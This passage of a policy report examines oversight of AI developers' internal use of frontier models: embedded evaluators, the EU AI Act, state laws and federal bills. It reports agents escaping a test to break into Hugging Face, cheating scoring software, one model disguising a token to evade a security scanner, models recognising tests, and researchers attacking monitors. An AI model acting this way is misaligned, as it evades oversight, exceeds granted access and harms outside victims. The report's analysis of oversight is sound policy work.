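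Anthropic also separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for misconduct by people or models. It recommends that developers across the industry go further and show that even a malicious insider with the widest access could not use a model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, which would probably require controls that bind the chief executive. Meeting this standard would address much of Davidson and colleagues' concern about concentrated power, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do so alone.

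OpenAI paused without having made a pledge like the one Anthropic withdrew, so a company's written promises are a poor guide to its behaviour. They are still useful to outsiders, who can point out when a company breaks or changes them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, like the companies' own policies, so a developer could break its promises under the accord without breaking the law.

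### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an interface much like the one customers use. This can show what a model can do, but not what an internal agent is allowed to access or whether anyone follows up on alerts. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where they can also examine internal systems and documents and question staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments and proposes rules for later ones.

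In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including one that would have been very hard to notice from outside.

The second was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which they spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put its data together, and they obtained a more complete set of transcripts after finding gaps in the first. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was also far too much material for a small team to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

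In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. These commitments improve on a company's own assurances, but how much they achieve will depend on the terms, because a developer could call evaluators "embedded" after letting them briefly visit a team it chose.

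A developer's own tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, according to Charnock and colleagues, yet the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Tests of a finished model can also mislead because models learn to recognise them. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. If a later model stopped mentioning this but still recognised tests, its final results could look reassuring. Evaluators who can examine versions from the middle of training are more likely to notice the change.

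### What a credible assessment would need

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the developer's models are aligned. To their knowledge, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of permissions and security controls. This gap is serious because the case for separate rules on internal agents depends mainly on what those agents can access. Evaluators could test whether an agent can escape its sandbox or obtain computing power it was not given, and compare its actual permissions with those its task requires.

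Under the proposal, evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing anything else they asked for. Assessments would run continuously, since a developer may change its agents' permissions the day after a visit ends. A serious incident would prompt a separate investigation.

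Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. This would help prevent redactions as heavy as those in METR's later study of Anthropic. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if the company failed to act.

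Banks and nuclear plants already accept inspectors on their premises. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must give inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to relevant systems. American nuclear plants must escort visitors through protected areas. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. AI developers could use similar measures to protect trade secrets and stop evaluators from moving straight to a competitor. An evaluator working on a company computer in a locked room may pose less risk of a leak than one who receives the same material over the internet.

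Developers also worry about what evaluators might find. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could be used against a developer in the same way. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk, but suggest a contract could let a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause would be a mistake in a regular assessment, because a developer that could leave after seeing the findings would have more control over the public record than any right to redact would give it.

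Bank and nuclear inspectors have legal authority, which is the greatest difference between them and evaluators embedded at AI companies. An embedded evaluator needs the developer's invitation, and a developer that expects bad findings can withhold the invitation or not renew it. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, so a developer that refuses to work with one of them could have few others to choose from.

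### What outsiders still have to take on trust

OpenAI has voluntarily adopted some useful controls, including monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools, training without live internet access and a rule that staff should stop when they cannot explain an alert. These controls required computing power and caused weeks of delay. Outsiders cannot confirm that the controls work as described, or that OpenAI had good reasons to resume when it did.

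Outsiders also cannot tell how often a developer should have paused but did not. They know only of cases that a company disclosed, a victim noticed, or an evaluator found while looking for something else. If a developer discovered that an internal agent had been exceeding its permissions for a month, and let it continue because a deadline was close, outsiders might not hear of it.

METR's record illustrates how much outside assessment depends on developers' permission. METR lists all its published assessments of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as partnerships with those companies. The only assessments it lists as having no company involvement are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights. Researchers can study a downloaded model without asking its developer, but they would still need the developer's permission to see how its own agents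 use the model.

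## Whether present law reaches internal use

Evaluators can examine a developer's internal use only if the developer invites them, but a legislature can require the developer to account for it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. The three state laws cover models that no customer uses, but they mostly require the developer to write its own rules, follow them and send officials short confidential reports. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers such models. None of the four laws itself specifies which employees may use an internal model, which safeguards must stay on or what an agent may access.

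### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the market or puts one into service. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper, who draw on a 2025 analysis by Matteo Pistillo, infer that a developer's internal use of a system in the EU comes under the Act. The Act could therefore cover an agent working for engineers in a developer's Paris office but not the same agent working for their colleagues in San Francisco.

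Two research exemptions might still exclude the agent from the AI Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that happens before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper read this exemption as ending when internal use begins. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A deceptive model that safety researchers train in order to study deception would probably qualify. Kwon and Casper argue that an agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model would not, because its research serves a product.

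The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, so being covered as a system changes little for most internal agents. The duties that matter most to a frontier developer, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, apply to general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) mentions placing these models on the market but not putting them into service.

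Kwon and Casper get around this by citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. The recital treats a provider's own model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. An internal agent is nearly always such a system, because the developer has to connect the model to tools and data before it can do any work. The duties on general-purpose models would then cover most models that developers use inside the EU.

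The same recital also supports the other side, because it exempts a company's own model when the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Frontier models are the most likely to be in that class, and a company whose agents write most of its code would struggle to argue that they are inessential to its products. The broad reading therefore seems stronger. Its weakness is that it depends on a recital, which courts can use to interpret an article but not to create a duty that the articles lack.

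The European Commission's public position does not settle the dispute. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would cover the months in which a company uses a model internally before selling it. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that never reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act as "product legislation" and told Soares that there is no consensus on models still in testing.

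According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test in May 2026. The Commission apparently thinks an incident during testing can trigger the reporting duty, but if the models involved were already on sale, this is little evidence of how the duty applies to internal-only models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. She raises the question because OpenAI said an internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

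Even on the broad reading, some of the regulator's powers would be of little use. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, but none of these measures affects a model that is not for sale. Other powers would suit internal use better. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office can also obtain access to models, run independent evaluations and require mitigation.

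The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out the details of compliance. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, and must re-evaluate the model when, among other things, its "affordances" (the tools and access it has) change. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. But they define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable, so a developer could classify its own offices as a low-risk environment and apply weaker safeguards there.

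Kwon and Casper add that the code requires a detailed Model Report only when a company places a model on the market. For an internal-only model, they expect regulators to get mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. This seems to conflict with their reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal agent counts as placing it on the market, the developer should have to provide a Model Report. The AI Office could state which view it takes.

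### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

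This revenue test is poorly suited to internal use. A well-funded company could train a frontier model, use it only for its own research and have no revenue. It would still have to report the most serious incidents, but none of the duties described below would apply to it.

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report on a model only when it deploys that model, so a model used only internally doesn't need one. But the law covers internal use in two other ways.

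The first is the safety framework that each large developer must publish. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with whatever framework it publishes. If a company's framework said that an engineer must approve every training run an agent launches, letting agents launch runs without approval would break the law. The company could change the framework at any time, but it would have to publish a material change within 30 days and justify it. This makes SB 53 stronger than a purely voluntary policy. A developer could still get around the requirement by writing a vague framework, which would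 leave little to breach.

Under the second route, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. "Any" could be read to mean that a developer with no assessment has nothing to send. But a developer whose framework promises assessments would breach the framework by not making them.

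All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An agent that could leak a few thousand people's medical records would not meet this test. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

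### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, bringing the act much closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. They also define "deploy" and "catastrophic risk" the same way.

New York's law differs from California's mostly by giving the state more control. Under the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Fines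 rise to $3 million for repeat violations. However, the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The first audits are due in 2028. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

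The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. This improves on the embedded assessments that developers have invited so far, because a developer cannot lawfully refuse an audit. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that Zatko wanted the FTC to avoid after his experience at Twitter. And because the audit tests compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework.

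Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and its framework and audits in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The clause on internal-use summaries has no start date of its own. Read literally, it applies from January 2027, when the act takes effect, but a developer could argue that it makes sense only once the framework is required. The state could avoid a dispute by saying which date it will enforce.

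Tam notes that Connecticut has also legislated, but only on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblowers.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper reviewed these laws in January 2026, before New York's final amendment and the Illinois act. They found three gaps, which the later laws have only partly closed.

The scope of present law is unclear because neither California nor New York defines using a model "extensively" inside the company, and Illinois copied the phrase without a definition. If fifty engineers used a model every day for three months, the company could still call it a trial. Kwon and Casper suggest defining the trigger by what the model does, such as work the company relies on, or by a measurable limit, such as the total computing used to run it. Defining it by what the model does is closer to the risk but depends on what the company reports. A measurable limit is easier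 to check, but it could cover a harmless model that many people use and miss a dangerous one that few people use.

But the gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper imply. In all three state laws, "extensively" qualifies only the requirement that a framework describe the review for deciding to use a model. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries have no such qualifier, so a developer cannot avoid them by calling its use a trial. New York could also settle the word's meaning, because its new office has the power to make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions by January 2027, but "extensively" is not one of them.

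The second gap is that reporting dates are fixed while internal systems change daily. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then adjusts it every day in February by retraining it on company data and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting. Products used by customers change this way too, but customers need stable versions and would notice the changes.

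Kwon and Casper think the state laws partly address this by making each developer set its own criteria for when it has modified a model enough to require disclosure. But those criteria apply only to the transparency report, which a developer must publish only when it deploys a new or modified model to outsiders, so they don't cover a model used only internally. The EU's code does better by tying a new evaluation to changes in a model's tools or computing power. But a signatory has to update its safety justification only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that justification, and the signatory itself decides whether it has such grounds. A rule requiring a report whenever agents first received a listed permission, such as write access to training code, would leave less to the developer's judgement.

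The third gap is that regulators cannot see which internal models exist. Officials can often demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for and whom to ask. New York and Illinois now require large developers to file disclosure statements, so officials know whom to ask but still not what to ask for. New York's statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models.

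Regulators also have to take the quarterly summaries on trust, because none of the state laws requires a developer to attach its test results. Kwon and Casper found no independent check in the laws they studied. From 2028, the Illinois audits will provide one, at least on whether the company followed its own procedures. Until then, officials depend heavily on employees who report problems. California's whistleblower provisions protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an ordinary engineer who sees an agent misbehave. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

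### Eight months of internal use

Suppose a Californian company earned $2 billion in 2026 from selling older frontier models. On 1 February 2027, its whole staff starts using a new model, which took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and which the company never sells. They stop using it on 30 September, when a better model replaces it.

| | Before use begins | During the eight months | What the public learns about this model |
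|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | The published framework must cover internal use, and the company must follow it | Confidential summaries every three months by default; incident reports within 15 days | Nothing specific |
| **New York,** if the company develops or operates the model partly there | A disclosure statement and a similar framework | Summaries every three months unless the state agrees otherwise; incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing specific |
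| **Illinois,** if the company operates frontier models there | A disclosure statement | Incident reports within 72 hours; probably summaries; no compulsory framework or audit until 2028 | Nothing specific |
| **EU,** if staff use the model there | On the broad reading, the duties on general-purpose models apply | New evaluations after certain changes; reports of serious incidents | Probably little |
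| **Federal law** | No general duty | No general duty; other laws may apply to particular harms | Nothing |

If the company keeps to calendar quarters, California receives summaries on 31 March, 30 June and 30 September. The first arrives after staff have used the model for two months. If the company lets its agents change the code that trains the next model on 10 April, it need not tell the state until 30 June, 81 days later. Even then, the summary has to mention the change only if it matters to the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. If the company had told California that it would report every six months, and the state had accepted that as reasonable, officials might receive only one summary while the model was in use.

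The company's duties under New York's RAISE Act depend on facts that outsiders could not easily check. If an engineer in its Manhattan office uses the new model, the model is arguably operating partly in New York. If the company keeps that office on an older model, the Act may not apply to the new one. The first Illinois audit would come too late to examine the company's use of the model as it happened. The company could have told the public nothing about the model during those eight months without breaking any of these laws.

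### Why the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so all three laws would probably treat the break-in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of event.

Two of them, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model, require death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

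Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" also counts. The agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody was supervising, which is the kind of conduct required. A regulator might argue that even limited damage counts if the same conduct could have caused a disaster. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when harm on that scale occurs, and no one has reported damage to Hugging Face anywhere near $1 billion.

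The last kind, which is the closest fit, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute that most of these conditions were met. The agents escaped by exploiting technical weaknesses, which is not obviously deception. They did try to cheat the scoring software, but a scoring program may not count as a control. OpenAI was also testing the agents' hacking skills, although it had not designed the test to make them escape. And the developer is the first to judge whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

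The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff earlier in 2026 raises a similar problem. It disguised an authentication token to get past a security scanner, which looks more like a deceptive technique against the developer's controls. But it told its user what it was doing, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the episode did not make a catastrophe more likely.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the day after it identified its own agents, so a duty to report would not have sped up that disclosure. Such a duty could have made more difference with the Medicare portal, where OpenAI took 30 days after discovering the breach to email the Australian government. But the state laws require a report to state officials, not to the victim. The EU's code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents that signatories must report, fits both cases much better than the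 state definitions.

A Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 lists other laws that fill some of the gap. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. The FTC could act against a developer that misrepresented its safeguards, as it did against Twitter and Uber. But if a company notices alarming behaviour in a test and no such harm follows, it may have no clear duty to tell the public.

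The simplest fix would be to define a reportable incident by what the agent did. A developer would have to report whenever one of its agents entered an outside system without permission or disabled a monitor, regardless of whether any damage followed. This would produce more reports than the current definition, including some trivial ones, but officials could learn from near misses before anyone died.

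### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

The public still has little evidence of how well SB 53 works for internal use, partly because of the law's design. California's first report on critical safety incidents is not due until January 2027, and it will combine and anonymise the incidents it covers. The report does not have to mention the internal-use summaries, so the public may not learn how many developers sent them or whether officials found them useful.

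The fullest review so far is Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The review considers the law a critical first step that should not be the last. It recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

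The review also leaves some basic choices open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A year after the law passed, the verification part of "trust but verify" was evidently less developed than the trust part. Some of the review's contributors, who know the subject well, have since joined Anthropic or the state office that receives the reports, so they are not entirely detached from the subject.

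New York and Illinois both copied the structure of California's SB 53, including the undefined term "extensively" and the high threshold for incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate across the country.

### Federal proposals

Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by late November 2026. They differ most on whether a company's duties begin when it releases a model or before then.

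Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a federal evaluation programme that tests for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not it had released anything. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, and its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system that has not complied. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill would have no way to enforce its rules on a model that never leaves the company. Officials also would not know to request the weights of a model if they did not know it existed.

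Anthropic's draft bill would reach further in one respect. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that a federal judge could halt a model's "release or use" at the request of the Department of Commerce. In its ordinary sense, "use" includes the developer's own. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. A court might therefore have been unable to stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face attack, unless the government could show that a much worse attack was likely.

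The draft's other provisions may matter more in ordinary times. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer as well as its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds. Anthropic's published framework, on which the draft builds, has a better threshold than the state laws. It would cover developers of very large models that exceed $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, so a company that kept its best model in-house and sold nothing could still meet the spending test.

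The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is revising, would also expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. Its disclosure and audit duties would begin when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This trigger suits internal agents well because it depends on what they do. It would need a careful definition, since people at Anthropic still supervised all the measured research in August 2026. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

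Another bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to the Reuters explainer. This would cover many of the near misses that the state laws leave out. Tam reports that other bipartisan proposals include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. How much these proposals would affect internal agents depends on the drafting. A power to halt "deployment", as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines it, would not stop a company from running a model internally.

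A federal law could also remove existing protections. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it displaced the quarterly summaries without requiring something similar, officials would know less about internal use than they do now. The revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so Illinois could probably keep its audits if the federal ones were weaker.

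## What the same rules would cost and who would gain

Applying the customer rules to internal use would probably have little effect on most engineers, because models refuse few of their tasks. It would hinder security researchers and safety testers more, unless they could get exceptions. If staff also had to wait for each new model to be tested before using it, everyone's work would slow down, including safety research.

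### Work that needs fewer refusals

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a rough idea of how much customer safeguards reduce a model's performance in ordinary research. Anthropic offers one model in two versions. Fable 5.2, with full safeguards, is for the public, and Mythos 5.2, with fewer, is for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A loss of 0.7 percentage points would matter little to most researchers, but the benchmark covers science in general, not AI research. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic lists only the Mythos scores, so readers can't tell how much performance falls where the safeguards are strictest.

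Some internal work needs a model that won't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the company used a helpful-only version in some of its tests for catastrophic risk. A team testing whether a filter catches malware needs a model that will write malware, since otherwise it can't tell whether the filter or the model stopped the request. Stix and colleagues say developers routinely experiment with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. Every new model starts out this way, so a rule that staff may use only models that refuse harmful requests would stop developers from teaching models to refuse.

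### Access by identity and purpose

Developers already make exceptions for some outsiders. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI was shifting its focus from what its models could do to who was using them.

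By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in some web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only specialised teams can use, ran the attack and took control of the test server. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to be more permissive, not more capable. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, the kind of deception that gave attackers access to Twitter's internal tools in 2020.

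Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity use only. In June it added about 150 more, each of which first had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it began letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

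A developer could sort its own staff by purpose in the same way. A web designer would get the public version, an engineer who secures the company's servers would get the version for verified defenders, and a team that tests attacks on an isolated network would get the most permissive one.

The programmes would not cover every case. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from stealing credentials or attacking third parties' systems, so a helpful-only model for testing would require a higher level of access than outsiders normally get. Like other customer rules, the programmes also don't address whether an agent may change training code. And because the companies run these programmes themselves, outsiders don't know how often approved users misuse their access.

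### How long insiders had a model first

Release dates are public, but developers rarely announce when their staff began using a model. The table gives cases from Stix and colleagues, Anthropic and Transformer.

| Model | When insiders had it | When outsiders got it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Six months before release | March 2023 | Six months |
| Voice Engine, a speech generator (OpenAI) | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | More than a year |
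| TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests (Meta) | By 2024 | Meta used it only internally | No release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | Selected partners on 7 April 2026; no general release | 42 days for partners |
| The model that disproved the Erdős conjecture (OpenAI) | By about 11 May 2026 | Still unreleased in late July | At least 10 weeks |

The date for OpenAI's mathematics model comes from its posting on GitHub, and staff lost access to the model for part of the period.

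Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, on 9 June, 105 days after its own staff started using Mythos Preview. Fable's restrictions still kept ordinary customers from getting the same help with security work.

These gaps are broadly consistent with the America First Policy Institute's estimate that internal models were about two months ahead in early 2026. But they come only from disclosed cases, which probably include the most striking ones. Requiring developers to report the date each frontier model entered general internal use would produce much better figures with almost no effort.

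Some of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access protects the public. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Yet Anthropic's staff could use the model for much more than its partners could. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". The concern about hacking justified restricting access to the model's security skills, but it doesn't explain why only insiders could use the model for ordinary programming.

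### Whether release rules keep models inside

Kwon and Casper warn that if regulation focuses on release, companies may keep their most capable systems in-house, where oversight is weakest. They reason that AI that replaces scarce experts is very valuable to its developer, and that companies will organize themselves to keep that advantage.

Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by selling a model but lose $90 million because rivals would learn from it. Without rules, it would release the model and gain $10 million. If a law required $20 million of testing only for released models, the developer would do better by keeping the model in-house. If the same tests applied to internal use, it would pay the $20 million either way, and releasing the model would again leave it $10 million better off than keeping it in-house.

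The effect depends on how burdensome a release rule is. California, for example, mainly requires a public report on a newly released model, which would rarely change a developer's decision about whether to release it. A licence that took six months to obtain could often change that decision.

No direct evidence shows that a release rule has led a developer to keep a model internal. Neither Kwon and Casper nor Stix and colleagues offer data on this, and some of the longest known delays happened before the state laws existed. An Anthropic employee has said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic says that even its own scaling policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and it published a full system card anyway.

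Developers also have reasons unrelated to regulation to keep models internal. Stix and colleagues describe a company that goes from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, for which sales might matter little by comparison. It might also want to keep competitors from using its best model. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing powerful models in 2026, and sales help pay for the computing their research depends on.

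A release rule can widen the gap between when staff and customers get access to a model, even if no developer changes its strategy. If outside testers need 30 days and nothing else is holding up the release, customers wait 30 days longer while staff keep using the model. To detect strategic withholding as well, researchers could compare delays before and after a release rule took effect, at developers it covered and developers it didn't. They would need the dates of first internal use and the reason for each delay.

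### Cursor, Windsurf and computing power

Developers can also favour their own products by choosing who may buy their models. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In 2026 it agreed to be taken over by SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February and wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

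On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would not provide future ones. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI also wanted to ensure that customers used Astra, its forthcoming model, within those terms. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument". It notes that programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, so the cut-off would have done little to prevent misuse of existing models.

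OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it reversed the decision. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, since renamed Grok Build, will offer the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The new agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, but neither company has said what these are. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI data centre capacity. Whatever the reason, OpenAI found conditions under which it would supply a company it had refused to trust three months earlier.

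Anthropic had made a similar decision in June 2025, when it cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI and that computing power was scarce. After OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf, Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

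Kaplan's point about scarcity is hard to check because outsiders don't know how much computing power developers reserve for themselves. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code by a factor of 100 over about six months in 2026. The share must have started at 1% or less to rise that much, but no published figure shows where it ended. A regulator investigating a refusal to supply would need figures for both internal and customer use.

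Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing, among other things, the share of internal computing that internally deployed models use. However, they warn that publishing a sharp rise in that share could push competitors to speed up their own automated research.

### A fairness rule and dangerous capabilities

A fairness rule for AI could copy the one for BT, whose retail arm had to order telephone lines on the same terms as its rivals. A developer's staff could then use a model only if competitors could buy it on equal terms. This would help companies like Cursor and remove most of the staff's head start. It would also reduce the risk of a few people having capabilities nobody else has.

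A fairness rule with no security exception would have forced Anthropic either to stop using Mythos Preview or to sell it to competitors before suitable safeguards existed. Anthropic wrote on 2 June 2026 that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release of a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Seven days later it released Fable 5. The new safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, but outsiders could not check Anthropic's judgement on either date. A rule with a security exception would therefore need someone other than the developer to decide when the exception applied.

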